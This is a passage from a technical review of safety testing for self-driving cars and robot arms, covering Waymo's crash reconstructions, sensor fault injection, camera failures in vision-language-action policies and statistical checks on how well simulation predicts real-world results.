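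Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would meet if neither took evasive action. Without this adjustment, if the human had been driving 20 mph over the limit, Waymo's car starting from the same position would have arrived later and might have missed the other vehicle. The researchers started Waymo's car before the other vehicle came within sensor range and let it drive normally. The other driver never tried to avoid the crash, which generally made the test harder. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result, though the repeats hardly differed.

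| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided all the initiator crashes by stopping at red lights, giving way and staying in its lane. It never needed an urgent manoeuvre, so this perfect result is less impressive than it looks. The responder results are a better test of how it handles other people's mistakes. It avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without hard braking or sharp steering. In all four crashes that it made less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path. The benefit varied widely. In one case the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%, while in another the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle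 hit Waymo's car from behind.

An obvious objection is that Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator, and all the authors were Waymo's. The outside firm was independent only in producing the reconstructions. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), a public summary, emphasized that the software avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which the Waymo vehicle was struck from behind. This is accurate but combines the easy initiator cases with the harder responder ones. The reconstructions also mostly left out surrounding traffic, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some crashes were avoided by small margins.

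More fundamentally, the study could find crashes that the software would prevent but not new ones that it would cause, because every scenario began as a fatal crash with a human driver. An independent laboratory using the same scenarios would have had the same problem. Similarly, a tester in the invented brake-light example who reran only the 22 scenarios that crashed with broken lights would find that working lights prevented 16 crashes but would miss the 2 that happened only with working lights. Scanlon and colleagues recognize that automated systems may cause different kinds of crashes from people, and say Waymo uses other tests to look for those.

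In later work on the same crashes, Waymo replaced the original human driver with NIEON, its attentive reference driver. Waymo released the paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, in 2022, and the engineering society SAE published it in April 2026. It covers the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's car had to act urgently. NIEON starts each case with the speed and position Waymo's car had when the conflict began.

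Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's software and 84% with NIEON. According to the published abstract, Waymo's software did better on injury risk in every case, which implies that it prevented all the crashes NIEON did and two more. The two therefore differed in whether they prevented a crash in only two cases, and both cases would favor Waymo's software by chance one time in four. Waymo's record on public roads is now much stronger evidence of how its cars compare with human drivers.

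### Moving only the hand

With a robot arm, a tester can often change one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. To test the arm that lowers a pan onto a counter, the tester moves only the person's hand, in steps of 10 centimetres, from 40 centimetres away from the landing spot to directly underneath the pan. The pan, the instruction and the arm's starting position stay the same. If the arm follows the same path every time, the policy is not responding to the hand. A single test with the hand 40 centimetres away would not have revealed this, because the arm would have looked safe.

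Swapping an object makes it harder to isolate the effect of danger. Replacing a spoon with a knife also changes the shape, weight and best grip, any of which could explain a different result. Turning the knife so that its blade faces the person changes the danger but not the object's shape or weight.

*HazardArena* (2026) builds safe and unsafe "twins" of manipulation tasks. The twins have the same starting conditions and require the same movement skills, but differ in one detail that makes one of them dangerous. In one pair, the arm has to put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. If a policy completes the safe task but makes no progress on the unsafe one, the reason is unlikely to be a general lack of skill. If it carries out both, it has the skill but does not recognize the danger. Because the instruction also changes between the twins, a policy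 that ignores instructions and always chooses the tray would look safe without recognizing the hazard.

The label "unsafe" may also be too simple. *SafeStage* (2026) uses the example of putting a hammer in a bin that contains something fragile. Whether this is safe depends on the hammer's path, how close it comes to the fragile object, whether they touch, and where everything settles. *SafeStage* therefore judges the physical interaction instead of the combination of objects. It also tests four policies with three versions of the instruction: the ordinary request, one with a general safety reminder, and one with a warning about the specific hazard. If only the specific warning prevents the hammer from hitting the fragile object, the policy can do the task safely, but only when the instruction identifies the hazard.

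## Sensor-fault scenarios

Most of the scenarios so far change the world but leave the policy's sensors working. But an arm whose camera froze two seconds ago will not detect a hand that has just moved under the pan, even if it normally responds well to hands. Fault injection deliberately corrupts, delays or removes a signal to test how the system responds. It can turn an ordinary scenario into a corner case without adding any road users or objects.

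### Broken sensors and bad conditions

A camera image can turn white because the image chip has failed or because the sun is low. The policy may receive almost the same image in both cases, but different safety standards apply. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system does not perform well enough for the conditions.

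| | Malfunction (ISO 26262) | Working sensor in bad conditions (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dropped or frozen frames, dead pixels | Glare, fog, dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Fading laser, miscalibrated mounting | Spray, pulses from another car's lidar |
| Satellite positioning | Constant bias, late messages | Jamming, reflections from buildings |
| What a self-check finds | Often a failed part or a missing message | Often nothing, because every part works |

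*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by cause. It places hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and environmental ones under ISO 21448. A fifth category covers combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. If one team tests broken parts and another tests weather, both may miss this case.

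The cause also determines where to find exposure data. Component failure records can show how often camera cables break, and weather records can show how often fog occurs.

### Three places to inject a fault

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead of the car. A tester can black out the camera image, delete the pedestrian from the list of detected objects, or deliver a correct list late.

| Injection point | What it is cheap at | What it hides |
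|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Corrupting existing recordings; testing any policy, including one without a separate object list | Whether a real sensor would fail in this way; which later module made the mistake |
| Perception output | Testing the planner quickly, without rendering images | Whether any sensor fault would produce this error |
| Message timing | Testing delays without changing any data | Errors in the data; delays caused by the car's own computer, if the simulator waits for each answer |

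Many vision-language-action models have no object list to edit, so a tester has to corrupt their inputs. Timing tests are most realistic on the computer that the car will carry. In this arrangement, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on that computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data.

### Simple fault models

For satellite positioning, a basic model is:

reading = true position + b + ε

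Here b is a constant bias and ε is random noise, drawn independently for each reading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres, averaging 16 readings of a stationary receiver reduces the error to about half a metre, but averaging does not reduce a 2-metre bias. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways bias of that size would put the measured position of a centred car 25 centimetres over the line. A test that adds only independent noise may therefore be too easy.

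The simplest dropout model removes each camera frame with a fixed probability. At 10 frames a second and a 10% loss rate, a car would almost never lose a full second of video. But a loose connector might cause a one-second outage every ten seconds, which would also lose 10% of the frames. At 15 m/s, the car would travel 15 metres during each outage. The tester therefore has to report how losses cluster as well as how many there are.

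With a delay, the policy receives a correct measurement of the past. At 15 m/s, data 200 milliseconds old puts a stationary obstacle 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres from its true relative position, so it seems 3 metres farther away than it is. Suppose the policy starts braking at 6 m/s² when the obstacle appears to be 20 metres ahead. The car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so with current data it would stop with 1.25 metres to spare. With the delay, the obstacle is really 17 metres ahead, and the car hits it at:

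√(15² − 2 × 6 × 17) ≈ 4.6 m/s

In the wrong-way case, where the gap closes at 61 m/s, the same delay produces an error of about 12 metres. If each message includes the correct measurement time, the software can compensate for much of this error. A wrong timestamp is a separate fault and needs its own test. A frozen frame is worse than a fixed delay because its age keeps growing. At 15 m/s, the error increases by 15 metres every second.

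### Linking a fault to a cause

ReGen, which works backwards from a behaviour to possible causes, can also propose a sensor fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the cause is GPS jamming, which ReGen turns into a call to add_gnss_noise() to add noise to the satellite-positioning signal in CARLA. This qualitative example shows that a cause proposed in language can become a corrupted signal, but it does not measure how well a driving policy copes.

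The cause of a fault determines which sensors fail together. Suppose the camera and the lidar are each unusable 1% of the time. If a tester corrupts them independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. If heavy rain causes all the failures, they could coincide 1% of the time, 100 times as often. The rain would also reduce tyre grip, which random sensor corruption leaves unchanged. A tunnel blocks satellite positioning signals until the exit and darkens the camera image, but the lidar keeps working.

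A language model can suggest a GPS jammer, but someone still has to decide how many metres of error it causes. A strong jammer may block the signal completely, in which case the fault should be modelled as dropout instead of added noise. The behaviour that ReGen starts from may also be the wrong response. For example, braking hard on a motorway because of a poor GPS signal could cause a crash that the car could have avoided by relying on lidar and a map.

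### From random faults to targeted ones

Most random faults do nothing visible, because the software soon receives new data and corrects itself. DriveFI, described by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, looks for the moments when a fault would matter. It calculates a safety margin:

δ = distance to the nearest object in the car's path − stopping distance

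A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. DriveFI predicts a fault's effect with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability distributions that follows the flow of data from perception to the controls. Jha and colleagues trained the network on normal runs and on runs with random faults. DriveFI sets one variable to a faulty value, predicts the car's next speed and position, and recalculates the stopping distance. It then runs full simulations only for faults predicted to be critical.

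In one example, the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s and accelerating when another car changes lanes ahead of it, cutting the margin from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command then jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer stop in time. It would have had much more room to recover if the same jump had happened before the lane change.

Jha and colleagues tested single faults in three scenarios with Baidu's Apollo driving the car. Each scenario had 2,400 camera frames and 41 possible faults per frame, and simulating all 98,400 combinations for one scenario would have taken 615 days. The network picked 561 faults from the three scenarios in under four hours. Of these, 460 caused a hazard in simulation, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. These 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those where the car first registered a pedestrian or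 began to brake.

DriveFI's claimed speed-up of 3,690 times leaves out the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. The comparison with random injection is also uneven. Jha and colleagues report that 5,000 random faults caused no hazards. If those faults had been drawn evenly from the same list as the 561 selected faults, about eight should have caused a hazard. But 2,400 of the random experiments flipped bits in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's driving system, and only 1.9% of those errors reached the controls. DriveFI is good evidence that timing matters, but it tests the whole system more than its sensors. Nearly a quarter of the 561 faults, for example, corrupted the throttle command.

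### Recent driving campaigns

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) measured how lost camera frames affect a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules. The software ran on an embedded NVIDIA computer connected to CARLA. Lost frames included those that arrived too late for the perception software to use. The table shows how often the car completed its manoeuvre.

| Frames lost | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
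|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

A tester who tried the fault only while the car followed another vehicle would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Testers therefore need to choose the driving situation as well as the fault.

Engineers prepared those tests by hand. Yuan and Kurdahi then trained a language model on 600 combinations of scenario and fault to add faults to existing scenario programs. On 200 new combinations, 96% of its programs for the modular system compiled, compared with 68% for a language model without this training. The generated tests reproduced the main pattern but were less accurate at the extreme, when 10% of frames were lost. There they gave a success rate of 62.3% for overtaking, almost 8 points higher than the hand-made tests.

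FADE, the system in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), searches for faults that defeat how Apollo combines camera and lidar data. It covers internal damage and outside conditions. According to Possenti and colleagues, it also injects several faults with the same environmental cause, which addresses the rain problem above.

Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed list of changes to recorded data. Possenti and colleagues describe one that tests 3D object detectors, some of which combine camera and lidar, against 27 synthetic corruptions, including weather, sensor noise and misalignment. Such benchmarks make detectors easy to compare, but they do not measure whether a missed object would have led to a crash, or trace each corruption to the part of the sensor that would cause it.

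The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues fills some of these gaps. It has 41 camera, 27 lidar and 26 radar routines, each with four levels of severity. It can apply a fault in repeatable bursts and labels every affected frame, so a developer can check whether a fault detector raises the alarm at the right time. The published demonstration consists of visual examples on recorded drives and does not rank driving systems.

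### Robot arms with failing sensors

Studies of vision-language-action models with failing sensors are few. Those described here all date from September or October 2026, and most concern cameras.

#### A black or frozen camera

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested π0.5 and GR00T, NVIDIA's robot policy, on LIBERO tasks. They either replaced a camera's images with black ones or kept repeating the last image. The wrist camera mattered more than the one watching the whole scene, and freezing reduced success more than blackout did. These are the results for π0.5 on one group of tasks when the wrist camera failed at the start:

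| Share of runs | Normal | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Pressed with over 100 N for several steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

A frozen wrist-camera image looks normal, so the policy keeps acting on it. For the first 20 steps, or about one second, the policy's movement commands were almost the same as with a working camera. After 50 steps, the directions of the two sets of commands had little in common, so a one-second test would have missed most of the danger.

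Blackout could also make the arm drop an object it was holding. When the wrist camera went black, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs without information about the arm's current position and in 4.0% with it. For GR00T, the figures were 42.7% and 6.7%. Suh and colleagues also report that, with this information, wrist blackout causes more drops than freezing. But for π0.5 the rates were 4.0% and 2.0%, or about six drops and three drops in 150 runs each, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

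They repeated some tests with π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, with ten trials per condition. The arm put a block in a bowl ten times out of ten with working cameras, nine times with the scene camera black and five times with it frozen. It failed every time the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successful trials with the scene camera black, the arm touched something it should not have. With a frozen camera, the real arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits the way the simulated arm had, so that part of the simulation needs more checking.

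*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also finds that losing one wrist camera can be more disruptive than losing both external cameras. Software can compensate for a blocked view only to a limited extent. *WARP-VLA* (2026) adapts a policy to changes in the wrist camera, but cannot fully compensate when the relevant objects are hidden from that camera.

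#### A shifted camera or wrong position reading

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks unchanged and varied the robot's set-up in 11 ways, at five strengths. Averaged over all the changes, the success rate of eight policies fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle strength and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the scene camera reduced success the most, to 44.8% at the middle strength. Twisting and sliding the wrist camera's bracket reduced π0.5's success from 96.9% to 67.4%, averaged over the five strengths.

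Training on altered camera views helped only with faults that changed the camera images. When the scene camera was rotated, this training raised one policy's success rate from 70.1% to 86.7%. But when the robot executed every command in a slightly rotated direction, as it would if the camera-to-arm alignment were miscalibrated, the training barely changed the success rate (66.3% with it, 67.3% without).

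An encoder measures the angle of a joint, so an encoder error makes the robot miscalculate the position of its hand. Cui and colleagues added noise to the hand position, rather than to individual encoders, in two places. Noise in the position reported to the policies had almost no effect, because the separate controller that moves the arm still had the true position. Adding 2 centimetres of noise to the controller's own estimate reduced one policy's success rate from 96.0% to 47.0%. A test that injected the fault only at the policy's input would have missed this weakness.

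Each run in *LIBERO-RIG* had only one fault. The position reading may matter far more when the wrist camera's image is also black, since Suh and colleagues found that policies then depend on the position reading to hold on to objects. Real encoder faults can also be constant offsets, which do not average out as random noise does.

None of these studies injects a bias into a force sensor, though the fault is easy to model by adding a constant to every reading. If an arm should stop when it presses with 20 newtons but its sensor reads 15 newtons too low, it would press with 35 newtons before stopping. In the case of the pan and the hand, this fault could lead to an injury even if the cameras worked perfectly. A policy that receives no force data would not respond to the fault, so the test would have to include the controller that enforces the force limit.

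### Detecting the fault and stopping safely

Task success is a poor metric for sensor-fault tests because an arm that detects a frozen camera and stops scores 0%, the same as an arm that sweeps everything off the table. A good response is to detect the fault, reduce what the machine attempts, and stop safely if the remaining sensors are not enough.

Software can detect a frozen camera with simple checks, such as looking for old timestamps or identical images, or testing whether the picture changes when the arm moves. In simulation, though, the check for identical images can mistake a working camera for a frozen one. Real cameras produce slightly different images of a still scene because of electronic noise, but a simulator without that noise produces identical ones.

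After detecting a fault, a car might slow down, leave a larger gap and rely on its other sensors. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, NVIDIA's system withstood some corrupted object data because a separate network detected free road. Stopping can be dangerous, since a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash and an arm that opens its gripper when it stops will drop whatever it is holding.

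Apollo has a monitor that checks for failed modules and a "guardian" that chooses an action to prevent an accident. Jha and colleagues found that 7.35% of the faults in NVIDIA's graphics processor made the driving software crash or hang, and expected backup systems to handle these cases. That expectation is reasonable, but the handover to the backup also needs testing. The tester should record how long detection takes, what the machine does in the meantime and where it ends up. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres during half a second of undetected failure. Runs with healthy sensors are also necessary, to catch a system that stops unnecessarily.

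Some methods instead try to keep the robot working when sensors fail. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) removes inputs during training so that a two-arm policy learns to cope when all its cameras cut out. Suh and colleagues tried both training with black images and replacing the policy's internal representation of the faulty image. Both methods improved success in some conditions, but they could also increase unintended contact or disturb nearby objects.

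*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions* uses a world model to fill in missing outside camera views. This may help the robot arm finish its task, but if a hand reaches in after the camera fails and no other sensor detects it, the generated view would probably not show the hand. Slowing down or stopping is safer near people.

### Faults in generated sensor data

World models may also be poor at simulating the faults themselves. A model trained on recordings from healthy sensors learns that the picture changes when the robot moves and that objects stay visible between images. Frozen or black images break these patterns. If a tester feeds the model a black image, it may soon generate a plausible room instead, which removes the fault from the simulation. This is an inference from how the models are trained, not a measured result.

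To simulate dropout, freezing or delay, the tester can generate clean images and corrupt only the copy that goes to the policy. The world model should keep the clean images as its history, because a fault in that history may distort everything it generates afterwards.

Fog and glare are harder to add this way because they depend on distance and the position of the light. A world model trained on footage of foggy roads may generate them convincingly, but the lidar data has to match. If the camera image turns grey while the simulated lidar still detects a car 200 metres away, the policy can rely on a sensor that real fog would weaken.

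## Measuring whether simulated results predict real ones

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can make test results misleading. A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures, which gives false confidence. A simulator can also raise false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time fixing faults that exist only in simulation.

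### Four parts of the gap

| Part | Example of an error | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Simulated lidar detects a car that real fog would hide. | Run the policy on real and simulated sensor data from the same scene. |
| Physics | A simulated cup never slips. | Send the same commands to the real and simulated machines and compare how they move. |
| Behaviour of others | Simulated drivers always brake for the ego vehicle. | Compare simulated reactions with recorded ones. |
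| Distribution of scenarios | Half of the simulated trips are in rain, compared with a tenth of real ones. | Compare the frequencies with data from real use. |

The distribution can be wrong even if every run is accurate. Suppose a policy fails on 20% of wet trips and 1% of dry ones. Its failure rate would be 10.5% in the table's simulator but 2.9% in reality.

Errors can also cancel out. If the simulated brakes are too strong and the simulated camera detects cars too late, the total number of crashes may match the real one. The simulator would still give wrong results for any scenario that depends mainly on the brakes.

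Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Of these, 94% report some measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) use more than one family of metrics, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. Showing that simulated images look real does not establish that a policy drives the same way on them as on real images. Even the 61 studies that use several families of metrics do not necessarily show which simulation error changed a test result.

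### The same average with different failures

Suppose a tester runs a robot arm in 100 real scenes and in simulated copies of them:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 80 | 10 |
| Simulated failure | 10 | 0 |

The success rate is 90% both in simulation and on the real arm, but the simulator missed every real failure and reported ten that did not happen on the real arm. The real arm might drop glasses because its camera sees through them, while the simulated arm drops sponges because the simulator models them as rigid. A developer who relied on the simulator would try to improve how the arm handles sponges, not glasses.

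Only paired trials, which run the same scene in simulation and in reality, can show whether the two give the same result in a given scene. Some pairs will disagree by chance even if the simulator is perfect. For example, if a policy fails at random in 10% of runs, the results will differ in about 18 of 100 pairs. Testers can allow for this by repeating each scene several times.

### Correlation and rank violation

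Most validation studies compare several policies instead of individual scenes. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated rate, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) are to a straight line:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

It is 1 for a perfect rising line and about 0 if the rates have no linear relationship.

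Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each pair of policies:

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

The tester finds each policy's largest violation and averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

A score of 0 is perfect. Confusing two policies that are nearly equal in reality adds little to the score, while confusing a good policy with a bad one adds a lot.

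A simulator can do perfectly on both measures and still be wrong about every policy:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 85% |
| C | 80% | 90% |

Here r is 1 and MMRV is 0, but each simulated failure rate is half the real one. If a developer required a 90% success rate, policy C would pass in simulation and then fail one real task in five. If C's simulated success rate were 84% instead, the simulator would rank B above C. Their real success rates differ by 10 points, so MMRV would be (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. The value of r would fall to 0.76.

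Pearson correlation also depends heavily on which policies the tester includes. Suppose three good policies succeed in 80%, 82% and 84% of real trials, and their simulated success rates are 84%, 80% and 82%. The correlation is −0.5. Adding one poor policy that succeeds in 5% of both real and simulated trials raises it to 0.997, although the simulated results are no more useful for choosing among the good policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports Pearson correlation and MMRV together with Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

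### SIMPLER and its limits

Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced MMRV in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They built SIMPLER, which simulates two common robot set-ups, to test policies trained on real data. They intended it to show developers which of two policies was better, not to replace real trials or reproduce exact success rates.

They worked on the differences in physics and appearance between the simulation and the real world. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints until the simulated gripper followed the recorded path. To match the real scene's appearance, they pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures and colours onto the objects and the arm.

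For six policies on three groups of tasks, the average correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Three of the six were versions of the same policy saved at different stages of training, one of them at the beginning. A trained policy is easy to tell from an untrained one, and including both can raise the correlation, as in the example above.

Matching only some of the simulation's visuals to the real scene could make its results less predictive of real ones. In the drawer tests, MMRV was 0.087 without any visual matching and 0.142 when the background and drawer matched but the robot did not. It fell to 0.050 when all three matched, but real and simulated success rates still differed by 13.6 points.

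SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that nobody had yet tested on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. When Li, Hsu and colleagues covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base was again more sensitive than another policy, RT-1-X. This is stronger evidence for the simulator than a correct ranking, because the simulator predicted what would cause a failure.

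*AutoEval* (2025), a later study that shares two authors with SIMPLER, was less favourable. It compared SIMPLER's results with those from a system that runs real robot trials with little human help. It reports that SIMPLER sometimes matched reality well, but that one policy did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink and often succeeded with a real one. A simulator's reliability can therefore vary with the policy, so good agreement for six policies may not extend to a seventh.

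### Comparisons with video world models

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a video model on robot recordings, ran policies in it and used GPT-4o to judge whether each run succeeded. They compared the success rates with those from LIBERO's own simulator. The video model's success rates ranked the policies correctly but were too low for actions like those in its training data and too high for unfamiliar ones. Overestimation is worse for a safety test, because a policy about to fail in a rare situation may well be taking unfamiliar actions.

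The later conference version, *WorldGym*, started its simulations from camera images of real robots and reports that its results correlate highly with real success rates. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison in five world models, using three policies and 17 tasks. It also checked the automatic judge on 48 recordings of real trials. The judge scored six of the 24 failures as successes and was right about all the other recordings, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

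*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) tested three policies on a real arm and in a world model, starting from the same camera images in both. The model closely predicted how well the policies followed instructions, but underestimated how often they completed the task. It simulated collisions and sliding objects inaccurately, and sometimes left out the retries that policies made on the real arm after a failed attempt. About 19,000 of its 95,599 training recordings showed failures, but Guo and colleagues say many kinds of failure were still missing. They claim the model can rank policies accurately, but they compared only three, and a random ranking of three would be right one time in six.

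*ProWorld* compares its own model with Ctrl-World on 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation with real success rates was 0.95 for ProWorld and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Adding failures to ProWorld's training data raised its correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, it lowered the fitted prediction from 26% to 19%. The correlation hardly reflects this substantial improvement.

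*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* ran eight policies 4,188 times and reports the highest correlation, an r of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The result is good evidence that world models can rank current policies, as the Veo study also found. However, overall scores cannot show whether a policy fails in the same scenes, or for the same reasons, in simulation as on real robots.

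*WorldFailBench* examined failures on a real G1 robot. One world model's error in predicting the stage at which policies failed was 0.83 for sweeping up trash but 0.40 for collecting clothes. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model validated on one task will be accurate on another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that new policies may reach unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the model.

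### Checks on driving simulators

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) replaced the simulated parts of a driving test with real ones step by step. They used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks, and tested an end-to-end neural network and a modular system.

| Set-up | Car's motion | Sensor data |
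|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

This design helps identify the cause of a mismatch. The likely cause is the simulated physics if a failure appears only once the motion is real, and probably the simulated appearance if it appears only once the sensor data is real.

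Software-only tests showed too little variation because the simulated car moved too predictably. Using the real car made the motion more realistic, but the sensor data was still artificial. Mixed reality reproduced the real failures best, and errors in the sensor data affected driving more than errors in the motion did.

The obstacles stood still, so the study did not test whether simulated drivers react realistically. The driving software ran on the same workstation in every set-up, which made the comparison fair but excluded delays from the car's own computer. Results from a small indoor car may not apply to a full-size vehicle at motorway speed, a limit of such platforms that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also point out.

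In some studies, different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and the results also differed from reality. Running one policy in several simulators is therefore a useful but limited check. Conflicting results mean that at least one simulator is wrong, but simulators may agree because they share an error, such as assuming that every driver keeps to the correct side of the road.

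In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), one camera-only policy did well on six driving benchmarks without separate tuning for each, which suggests that it is not specialized for a single benchmark. But each benchmark has its own metric, so the scores do not show whether the benchmarks agree, and the paper reports no comparison with road tests.

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark that pairs each ordinary route with a counterfactual variant, explicitly does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. The results can show that a policy generalizes poorly in CARLA, but not how often it would fail on the road.

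### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

If a simulator's errors are measurable, a tester can correct for them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The tester runs n scenes both in reality and in simulation, and a further N scenes only in simulation. With Y for a real score and f for a simulated one, the basic version is:

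estimate = average of f over the N additional runs + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

If the simulated success rate is 65% and the policy does 10 percentage points better in reality across the paired runs, the estimated real success rate is 75%. SureSim's main version also includes the simulated runs from the pairs when calculating the simulated success rate, which uses the data more efficiently.

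The method makes four assumptions:

- All the scenes are independent random draws from the same distribution, which represents the conditions the tester cares about.
- The tester chooses at random which scenes to run in reality.
- The same procedure converts every real scene into a simulated one.
- Scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1.

If the method's assumptions hold, a 90% confidence interval contains the true average at least 90% of the time, even with few trials. The method does not assume that the simulator is accurate, so a poor simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid.

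#### Two worked cases

The amount of real testing that simulation saves depends on how consistent its errors are. The standard error of the estimate is:

√[variance of (Y − f)/n + variance of f/N]

In these invented cases, a tester has 100 pairs and 2,000 additional simulated runs, and the real success rate is 0.75:

| | Weak match | Close match |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs succeed | 60 | 70 |
| Only the real run succeeds | 15 | 5 |
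| Only the simulated run succeeds | 5 | 0 |
| Both runs fail | 20 | 25 |
| Average correction | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.19 | 0.0475 |
| Simulated success rate | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Standard error | 0.045 | 0.024 |

In the weak match, the difference is +1 in 15% of pairs and −1 in 5%, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.19/100 + 0.2275/2,000), or about 0.045. The 100 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or about 0.043, so the simulations have not helped. Millions more simulations would not help either, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the errors in the 100 pairs.

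In the example where simulated and real results match closely, the standard error is √(0.0475/100 + 0.21/2,000), or about 0.024. Reaching the same standard error with real trials alone would take about 320 runs.

The method saves no trials when the differences between simulated and real scores vary from scene to scene at least as much as the real scores do. A large average error alone does not cause this. If a simulator underestimated every score by exactly 0.10, a single pair of simulated and real scores would be enough to correct it.

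#### Experiments and savings

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took more simulated objects from an existing library. A run scored 0 if the arm never grasped the object and 1 if it completed the task, with partial scores in between. Because grasps are sensitive to position, they simulated each real starting position 20 times with small shifts and averaged the scores.

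The researchers took a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. Its paired real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7. With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations, the average width of the confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a version of π0 that put various objects in a box, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. These reductions are useful but modest, because the tester still needs most of the real trials.

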